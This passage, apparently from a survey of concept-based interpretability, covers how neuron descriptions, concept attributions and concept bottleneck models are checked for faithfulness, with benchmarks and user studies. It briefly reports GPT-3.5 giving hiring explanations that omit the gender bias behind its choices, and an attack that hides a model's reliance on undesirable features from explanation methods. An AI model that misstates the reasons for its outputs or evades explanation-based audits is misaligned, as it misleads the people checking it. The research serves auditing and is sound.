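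For example, suppose a neuron responds to "cold" only in complaints about food, and the description is "mentions of cold". On four words, "cold" (of soup), "cold" (of beer), "waiter" and "bill", the real activations are 8, 0, 0 and 0, while the simulator predicts 8, 8, 0 and 0. The correlation between real and predicted activations is 0.58, whereas the description "complaints about cold food" would score 1.

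According to Feldhus and Kopf, only about 1,000 of the neurons, or 0.3%, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short description could score well for them. The descriptions were also often too broad. The simulator may also distort the scores, lowering them through its own errors or raising them by guessing patterns well.

Other scores don't require predicting exact activations. Some test whether the activation separates texts that match the description from texts that don't, and others use human judgments or compare the description with a known name. Tests that use non-matching examples depend heavily on which ones are chosen. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) generates a description from at most five top examples, then checks it on further positive examples and random negatives. If a unit detects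 red buses, the description "vehicles" is too broad but could easily pass this check, because few random images show a vehicle.

A better approach is to include difficult negatives when writing the description. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) pairs activating images with similar images that produce little activation. Given both, vision-language models proposed more specific names that better distinguished the two sets.

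### Finding the concept in the input

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) shows where a unit's concept appears in an image and how much it contributes to the prediction. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the score of a class and passes it backwards through the network. Each unit j divides its relevance R_j among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

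R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j.

Here z_ij is what unit i contributed to unit j, and z_j is the sum of all such contributions. If a unit has a relevance of 2 and received 3 from one unit and 1 from another, those two units get relevances of 1.5 and 0.5. At the pixels, this gives an ordinary heat map that mixes all the concepts together. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) separates the concepts by keeping the relevance of one chosen unit in a layer and setting the rest to zero before continuing backwards. The map then shows only that unit's share, such as the part of the "dog" prediction that comes from fur.

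CRP provides better example images for naming a unit, though it does not supply the name. Achtibat and colleagues choose the images in which the unit is most relevant to a class, rather than those that activate it most. In a network that recognised safes, the most activating images for several units suggested "white strokes", while the most relevant ones showed white lettering, because many photographs of safes and other objects carried a watermark. One of these units also helped to recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so "watermark" would be too narrow a name. When a unit serves different classes in different ways, it makes sense to describe its role in each.

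Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026) give further evidence for choosing by relevance in *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*. They removed and restored units in networks that analyse drone images of floods. Ranking the units by activation predicted the effect on the output only slightly better than a random order, while ranking by relevance did much better. CRP also helped explain why the car detector had mistaken a roof window for a white car. The detector had relied unusually heavily on a unit for the side windows of white vehicles.

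In a user study by Achtibat and colleagues, people had to judge whether a black border had influenced a classifier. With CRP, they were right in 89.1% of the cases where it had and 72.6% of the cases where it had not. With Grad-CAM, the next best method, they were right in 74.9% and 52.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. However, participants knew which flaw to look for, and they rated CRP's explanations as the least clear.

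### Is the highlighted region right?

In *CE-FAM*, Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) start with a phrase that names a concept and look for the matching region of the image. They train a small network to predict CLIP's embedding of the image from the classifier's activations. The gradient of the phrase's score then determines how to combine many activation maps into one, so the concept does not have to correspond to a single unit.

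To test the region, they cut the map off at several thresholds, compute the IoU with the labelled mask at each, and take the area under the resulting curve (AUC). Even a random map scores well if the object fills most of the image, so they rescale the result:

normalised region accuracy = (AUC − AUC_random) / (AUC_ideal − AUC_random).

If the map has an AUC of 0.40, a random map 0.20 and an ideal map 0.70, the accuracy is 0.40. A region counts as a hit if its accuracy exceeds 0.5. The table shows the percentage of hits for a ResNet-50. WWW is another method that names units with CLIP. ImageNet-S contains only whole objects.

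| Method | Broden, best of four regions | Broden, first choice | ImageNet-S, first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE-FAM | 24.7 | 14.9 | 74.4 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 19.9 | 10.5 | 66.2 |
| WWW | 11.4 | 4.8 | 67.4 |

The first column overstates performance because it uses the labelled mask to pick the best of four candidates. A user has no such mask and would get a correct region for only about one in seven of Broden's concepts, even with CE-FAM. The regions are much more reliable for whole objects. CE-FAM was worse than CLIP-Dissect at colours, where a single unit may be enough. A region may partly reflect what CLIP associates with the phrase, since CE-FAM's additional network learns to imitate CLIP.

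### How to check a name

The following checks need only a few hundred inputs that played no part in choosing the name:

1. **Test middling activations.** Sample inputs from several levels, such as the top 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and some near the median. Ask people or a language model whether each shows the concept, without revealing the activation. If the name fits only the top level, report it as a name for strong activations.
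2. **Look for the concept without the activation.** Use an extractor or a text search to collect inputs that contain the named concept. If many produce no activation, the name is too broad or simply wrong. One can also remove the concept from an activating image and see whether the activation falls, as *LINE* (2026) does with an image generator. The generator sometimes leaves the concept in place or adds artefacts, so the edited images need checking too.
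3. **Compare rival names.** Include a broader name, a narrower one, something that often accompanies the concept, and names given to other units. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) applies the last of these to models that control robots. One description predicted high activation with an AUC of 0.97, but descriptions of other features reached 0.92, so it was accurate without being specific. With only 24 video clips per test, each AUC was uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction.
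4. **Repeat the checks on a second dataset.** This guards against a theme that comes from the first collection of inputs.

Take the group of patches that an annotator called "Police lettering", and suppose its direction is highly active in the following shares of new images:

| Images | Highly active |
|---|---|
| Police lettering in blue capitals on white | 90% |
| Other words in blue capitals on white | 85% |
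| Police lettering in other colours | 10% |
| White vans without lettering | 5% |

The top examples fit both "police lettering" and "blue capitals on white", but the second and third rows clearly fit "blue capitals on white" better. If no name fits, it is better to leave the direction unnamed and show examples from several activation levels. Oikarinen and Weng estimate that 20 to 30% of the units they studied have no simple description.

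## Checking whether the model uses the concepts

Whether a concept is in the input, whether the activations encode it, and whether the model uses it are separate questions. We can answer the last one only by changing the concept and leaving everything else the same. For example, to test whether a model uses the asphalt under a police van to recognize the van, we would change only the asphalt.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* that a concept's TCAV score can differ greatly from its effect on the model's predictions. They trained a network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones, using images in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. When they recoloured the bars in the test images, the predictions stayed the same, so the network had learned to ignore colour. Yet the TCAV score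 for colour was 1.0. ICON decomposition reduces such false positives, but only an intervention can show whether the network uses a concept.

### Deletion tests

The most common intervention is a deletion test, which removes the concept that an explanation ranks highest, runs the model again, and continues down the list. If the ranking is right, accuracy should fall quickly. The test for ACE greyed out the concept's pixels, the one for MCD painted over them, and the one for CRAFT set the amount of the concept to zero and rebuilt the activation. Since almost any removal does some damage, a good test needs a baseline. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares the result with removing the same number of randomly chosen concepts that also support the prediction.

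Kumar and Ahuja have two objections to these tests. The first is that it is unclear how to delete a concept. A grey patch over a wheel also hides part of the van's outline. Deleting a concept inside the network is also imprecise. Suppose "wheel" has the direction (1, 0) and "tyre" has (0.8, 0.6), and an image contains one unit of each, giving the activation (1.8, 0.6). Subtracting the wheel leaves (0.8, 0.6), which still has a component of 0.8 along the wheel direction. A later layer that uses this direction would still respond as if much of a wheel were present.

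Their other objection is that the altered input may be unlike anything the model has seen, and a model can behave unpredictably on such inputs. Kumar and Ahuja also cite an attack in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its dependence on undesirable features from explanation methods.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reviews several attempts to fix this problem. ROAR retrains the model on the altered inputs so that they become familiar to it. But the retrained model may rely on clues that the original ignored. ROAD fills in the removed region instead of retraining. Its developers also found that the region's shape can reveal the class. For example, a bird-shaped hole suggests that the image showed a bird.

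*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful only if its scores predict the effects of interventions within a set tolerance and the model was trained to handle interventions of that kind. For concepts, the second condition means keeping each edited value within the range observed in real data.

Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests, which seems too strict. If two rankings remove regions of similar size by the same method, the artefacts affect both, and a large difference between them is still informative. The size of a single drop is much harder to interpret. If painting over the wheels lowers the "police van" score by 0.35 and painting over an equal area elsewhere on the van lowers it by 0.30, only 0.05 of the drop is clearly due to the wheels.

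### SURF: computing the output from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja's alternative leaves the input unchanged and tests whether the explanation contains enough information to compute the model's output. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), uses a simple sum. If the explanation reports an amount c_ik of each concept k for class i, and gives the concept an importance α_ik, the surrogate's logit is

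ŷ_i = b_i + Σ_k α_ik c_ik,

where b_i is the constant from the model's own last layer. The surrogate has nothing to train. Kumar and Ahuja keep it this simple because a reader has to do much the same calculation to get from the explanation to the prediction. A complicated surrogate could reproduce the output well while the reader remained unable to.

SURF measures the error over all classes, both in the logits and in the probabilities. With p_i for the model's probabilities and p̂_i for the surrogate's, the probability error for one image is

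½ Σ_i |p_i − p̂_i|.

This is how much probability would have to move between classes to make the two distributions agree. It is 0 if they match exactly and 1 if they put all their probability on different classes.

To check the measure, Kumar and Ahuja built explanations whose quality they knew in advance. The last layer of a classifier is a weighted sum, so its own weights make a perfect explanation. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and then the concept directions too. The error should be zero for the original weights and grow with each replacement. They ran the same check on the measures that came with ICE and ConceptSHAP, using a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 101 kinds of object. The table shows the probability errors.

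| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random concepts and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE's measure | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's measure | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

ICE's measure rebuilds the activation from the concepts without using their importances, so random importances don't affect the score. ConceptSHAP's measure doesn't use them either, and it trains a network with about a million parameters to rebuild the activation. It gave the completely random explanation a far better score than the perfect one.

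Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven discovery methods on the same classifier, with five concepts per class. CDISCO, which is in the table, finds directions using a technique closely related to PCA.

| Method | Probability error | Average logit error | Same top class as the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% |
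| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. CRAFT and ConceptSHAP had about the same probability error as the random explanations. With more concepts, the weaker methods (CRAFT, ICE, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO) improved only slightly or got worse, while MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off. HU-MCD did better than MCD only with few concepts, although its developers had reported an advantage based on deletion tests.

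The ranking of the methods also changed with the task. On a network that predicts facial attributes, MCD reproduced 96.6% of the yes-or-no predictions, the sparse autoencoder 81.9%, and CRAFT 19.6%, which is much worse than guessing.

These results are a good reason to be cautious about reading predictions off a concept chart, but they are unfair to some methods. ICE and CRAFT find concepts from images of one class, and SURF also applies those concepts to images of the other 100 classes. Kumar and Ahuja identify this as a main cause of the errors.

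The units of the importances also matter. CRAFT's importances are Sobol indices, which are unsigned shares of variance, and the version of ICE in this test used TCAV scores. Neither was designed to be multiplied by an amount to give a logit. But Kumar and Ahuja calculated MCD's importances from the classifier's own weights, which have the right scale.

An error in the scale of the importances is enough to cause a large probability error. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If every importance in an explanation is a tenth of its true size, the logits become 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. The probability error is 0.47, even though the explanation ranks every concept and class correctly. A similar scale error may have occurred in the check with random importances, where the surrogate's top class still matched the model's 97.5% of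 the time.

A poor SURF score therefore means that a reader cannot calculate the output from the numbers shown, not that the concepts are irrelevant. A good score also has limits, because SURF applies only to the last layer and changes nothing in the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that sparse autoencoders, the best method in the table, do not predict the effects of interventions, because reconstructing an activation accurately does not give each direction a causal role.

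### The causal concept effect

Goyal and colleagues defined the quantity that an intervention should estimate. The causal concept effect (CaCE) of a concept C on a model f is

CaCE = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)],

where E is an average over inputs. The notation do(C = 1) means that someone sets the concept to "present" and leaves the rest of the scene alone, which is different from selecting inputs where it happens to be present.

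In the coloured-bars example, if both orientations are equally common, 90% of the green bars are vertical but only 10% of the red ones are. A perfect classifier's average score for "vertical" is therefore 0.8 higher on green bars than on red ones. Recolouring a bar doesn't change its score, so the CaCE of colour is zero. Comparing groups of images, as in the earlier example with detector errors, would be misleading here even with a perfect detector.

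The individual version (ICaCE) concerns a single input. If x′ is the input x with the concept changed from c to c′, then

ICaCE(x, c → c′) = f(x′) − f(x).

This is a useful standard for local explanations, and the average over many inputs is a useful standard for global ones. The hard part is producing x′. Goyal and colleagues trained an image generator on the classifier's training data and used it to produce pairs of images that differ in one concept. They warn that the generator can learn the correlations in that data, so that it adds a car whenever it generates a bicycle. The definition also assumes that one concept can change while the others stay fixed, which is false for mutually exclusive concepts.

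### From edited reviews to simulated documents

With text, people can write x′ themselves. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to rewrite 2,299 real restaurant reviews, changing only the food, service, ambience or noise. In one example, a rude waiter becomes friendly while the lobster and decor remain excellent. Five people labelled each of the resulting 15,089 texts for its overall rating and each of the four aspects.

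CEBaB let researchers compare the effect given by an explanation with the change in the model's output between two matched texts. Most of the methods tested, including TCAV and ConceptSHAP, could not beat a simple baseline. For a review that describes bad service, the baseline finds another that describes good service and has the same labels for everything else, then takes the difference between the model's outputs for the two reviews.

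Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, point out that CEBaB's texts are short, that it has only four concepts, and that a human rewrite only approximates what the reviewer would have written. Their benchmark replaces the human editors with a simulation whose causal structure is known:

1. Draw a value for each concept. A causal graph determines which concepts influence which, and random noise supplies the rest.
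2. Give GPT-4o the values, a fictional author and a template taken from a realistic document, and have it write a text. The temperature is zero, so that the same prompt should always give the same text.
3. To create the matching text, change one concept and keep the noise, author and template. Update any concepts that depend on the changed one, and have GPT-4o write the text again.

The reference effect is the difference between the explained model's outputs on the two texts. The three datasets each have at least eight concepts and texts averaging 310 to 350 words. In one, a model predicts from interviews with nurses whether they will experience violence at work. The other two tasks are diagnosing a disease from a forum post and rating job applicants from personal statements. The test sets contain 932 to 1,317 pairs.

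Toker and colleagues explained five models. They fine-tuned three small ones (DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters) and used Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o without further training.

### Size and order of the effects

LIBERTy scores explanations in two ways. Error distance is the average of three measures of distance between the reported effects and the reference effects, and is 0 for a perfect explanation. Order-faithfulness is the share of comparisons between two concept changes in which the explanation puts their effects in the right order, so 1 is perfect. If the reference effects on a class are I₁ and I₂ and the reported effects are M₁ and M₂, the order is right when I₁ − I₂ and M₁ − M₂ have the same sign.

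Suppose that making the service worse changes a review's score by −0.25, and making the ambience worse changes it by −0.02. An explanation gives these effects as −0.10 for service and −0.15 for ambience. The true difference is −0.25 − (−0.02) = −0.23, while the difference in the explanation is −0.10 − (−0.15) = +0.05. The signs differ, so the explanation has the order wrong. It gives ambience the larger effect, although the true effect of service is over twelve times as large.

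The errors in this explanation are 0.15 and 0.13, an average of 0.14. Another explanation might give −0.60 and −0.05. Its average error is larger, at 0.19, but it correctly ranks service first. The second explanation would be more useful to a restaurant owner who wants to know what the model responds to, and the first to someone who needs to predict the score after a change.

The table shows the results for explanations of single predictions, averaged over models and datasets. Like CEBaB's baseline, the matching methods look for existing texts that have the new value of the concept and otherwise resemble the original, then compare the outputs.

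| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by an encoder fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching by predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching by general sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching by an encoder without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting the text with Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
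| Erasing the concept from the activations (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Even the best method got about a quarter of the comparisons wrong on average. It did much better at explaining DeBERTa-v3 (error 0.16, order-faithfulness 0.88) than GPT-4o (error 0.48, order-faithfulness 0.70). The matching encoder is a fine-tuned DeBERTa, so it probably resembles the DeBERTa model it helps to explain. Results for other large language models will probably be closer to those for GPT-4o.

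Toker and colleagues also tested global rankings of the concepts, which let them include ConceptSHAP combined with TCAV. Matching again did best, but every method missed important concepts. On the job applications, work experience, education and race had the largest effects on GPT-4o. The best matching method listed age in place of race, which could mislead anyone checking the model for discrimination.

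The weak result for rewriting is surprising, because an earlier study found it the best method on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues think language models did well there because they edit text much as people do, and people wrote CEBaB's reference texts. LIBERTy's reference texts follow the causal graph instead.

Part of the disagreement is about which effect the user wants to know. In the job data, gender affects an applicant's quality only through other concepts, such as education and work experience. When LIBERTy changes the gender, those concepts may change too, and the reference effect includes their influence. But an employer may want to know whether the model would rate the same qualifications differently if the applicant's gender were different. Measuring that requires a rewrite that changes only the gender, not LIBERTy's reference effect.

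This cannot be the whole explanation, though. In a smaller test on the job data, telling Gemini to keep all other concepts fixed gave an error of 0.54 and an order-faithfulness of 0.58. The main results used an instruction that let dependent concepts change. The paper describes this instruction as the best, but it did slightly worse in the smaller test, with an error of 0.57 and an order-faithfulness of 0.54.

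LIBERTy is also limited by its synthetic texts and its simplified causal graphs. The simplification matters less than errors in the texts, because the benchmark only has to measure what the explained model does with the texts. If a text doesn't express a concept, changing the concept's value there doesn't test whether the model uses it. Thirteen annotators found that GPT-4o had expressed 94.2% of the intended concept values, but only 84.7% in the job data.

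### When the concept layer does not contain the concepts

In a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, the new classifier has to base its decision on the concept scores. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show why it may still not use the concepts themselves. They call a concept layer faithful if its scores match the concepts actually in the input. If they don't match, the classifier is using something other than the named concepts.

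As with the random strings that served as concept names, we can't tell from accuracy on the final task whether the model uses the concepts. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and we define two meaningless "concepts", c₁ = a₁ + a₂ and c₂ = a₁ − a₂. A classifier can recover a₁ as (c₁ + c₂)/2 and a₂ as (c₁ − c₂)/2, and then do whatever the original network did. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that the same is possible with random directions if the activations lie in a flat subspace and there are at least as many directions as the subspace has dimensions. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, concepts from three common sources were only slightly more accurate than the same number of random directions.

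They then used Elements, the dataset of computer-generated shapes, where the true concepts are known. For each model, they compared its learned classifier with an "oracle" classifier that applies the correct rule from concepts to classes. If the concept scores are right, the oracle should do well. With 36 classes, guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.03.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Learned classifier | Oracle classifier |
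|---|---|---|---|
| True labels on images from the task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True labels, 25% randomly changed | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| True labels on very different images | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The learned classifier was almost perfect every time, even when the concept scores were nearly useless to the oracle. Concept accuracy can also mislead, because most concepts are absent from any one image and predicting "absent" is usually correct. Grounding DINO rarely detected these shapes, so it could have high concept accuracy while missing the present concepts that a classifier following the true rule needs.

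These failures have two causes. One is that the images used to teach the concepts differ from the images in the task. To measure this difference, Schmalwasser and colleagues train a classifier to tell the activations of the two sets of images apart. If the classifier's error rate is ε, the difference is roughly 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. This measure correlated at over 0.9 with the concept layer's errors on new images. It needs no concept labels for the task, so anyone who borrows concepts from another dataset can use it.

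The other cause is systematic labelling errors. If a labeller marks a boat in every image that contains water, the concept layer learns to detect water. Random mistakes largely cancel out in training, which is why changing a quarter of the labels did so little harm. Training still leads to the right concept layer if the errors are unrelated to the activations, so Schmalwasser and colleagues propose measuring the correlation between errors and activations.

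That correlation alone is a poor way to choose a labeller. It was lowest for Grounding DINO (0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), so the paper prefers Grounding DINO by this criterion. But the oracle classifier performed by far the worst with Grounding DINO's concepts. Where the correct rule is known, running an oracle classifier on a small hand-labelled sample seems a better check.

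Correct concept scores don't show how much a model uses the concepts. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) estimates how much of the effect on the output passes through the concepts that are active in an image. On the CUB bird photographs, the share was 41.6% for a concept bottleneck model and 91.3% for a new design in which absent concepts contribute nothing, although both predicted the concepts about equally well. The lower share is not necessarily a fault, because the lack of a crest can help identify a bird, but an explanation that lists only the features present would omit that evidence.

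### Is a readable but unfaithful explanation still useful?

Some researchers consider an unfaithful explanation worse than none, because people may believe it. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job and to explain its choice. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. The explanations mentioned age, skills and character but never gender, so an employer who read them would have had no reason to suspect a bias.

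In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about medical images, where an explanation may name a plausible sign of disease when the prediction depends on an artefact. They want independent audits of concept explanations. Their own audit alters parts of retinal images and records how the concept scores change, so it tests the extractor more than it tests whether a diagnosis uses the extracted concepts.

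In the user study *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), laypeople tended to place more trust in explanations that were more faithful to the model, although not all of those results were significant. People who knew the subject placed more trust in explanations that agreed with their own knowledge. A plausible explanation of a badly flawed model could therefore convince the experts asked to check it.

People's reported trust is also a weak guide to how they act. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared fairly faithful explanations with random ones for a classifier that was 97% accurate. People reported similar trust in both cases but followed the classifier's recommendations more often when they saw the more faithful explanations.

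An explanation may teach people something true about a model even if it doesn't reproduce the model's probabilities accurately. CRAFT did badly on SURF's probability error, but in its developers' user study it helped people predict a biased classifier's outputs. ConceptSHAP also did badly on SURF, but in the prediction test by Sun and colleagues, its explanations of text classifiers raised people's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points on beer reviews and 7.5 on news. These studies used different models from the SURF benchmark, so the comparison is loose.

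Concept-based explanations do not always help users, however. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), 240 people looked for the attributes that a biased image classifier relied on. Those who saw only a range of images with the classifier's predictions did better than those who saw concept-based explanations. Showing images with predictions takes almost no effort, so a concept-based explanation is hard to justify if it does not help users more.

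Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, studied people making decisions with the help of a concept bottleneck model. In one experiment, 104 people played blackjack while a model suggested moves. With an accurate model, players chose the best move 84.6% of the time without explanations and 91.0% when they also saw the concepts the model had detected, such as the value of their hand. With a less accurate model, the figures were 78.1% and 81.4%. The overall improvement was barely statistically significant.

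In the other experiment, 12 doctors with expertise in skin disease diagnosed ten images with a model that was correct on seven of them. They could change the model's concept values and see its new diagnosis. On images where they changed nothing, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, above its 70% accuracy across the ten images. On images where they changed values, they agreed with its original diagnosis 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues take this to suggest that interacting with the concepts helps people judge when to trust a model. But the doctors chose where to make changes, and they probably chose images where they already doubted the model.

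Changing the concept values seldom improved the model's answers. The doctors made 93 changes, but only 14 altered the diagnosis. The model's accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell, even where the concept values became more accurate. The doctors evidently expected some concepts to affect the model's diagnoses more than they did.

On this evidence, a readable explanation whose faithfulness is unknown is useful when someone will test it. If it gives snow as the reason for "wolf", a developer can edit the snow out of some photographs and find out within minutes whether the model relies on it, so a wrong explanation wastes little time. A patient or job applicant given the same kind of explanation for a decision cannot run that test, so whoever provides it should first measure the effect of the named concepts.
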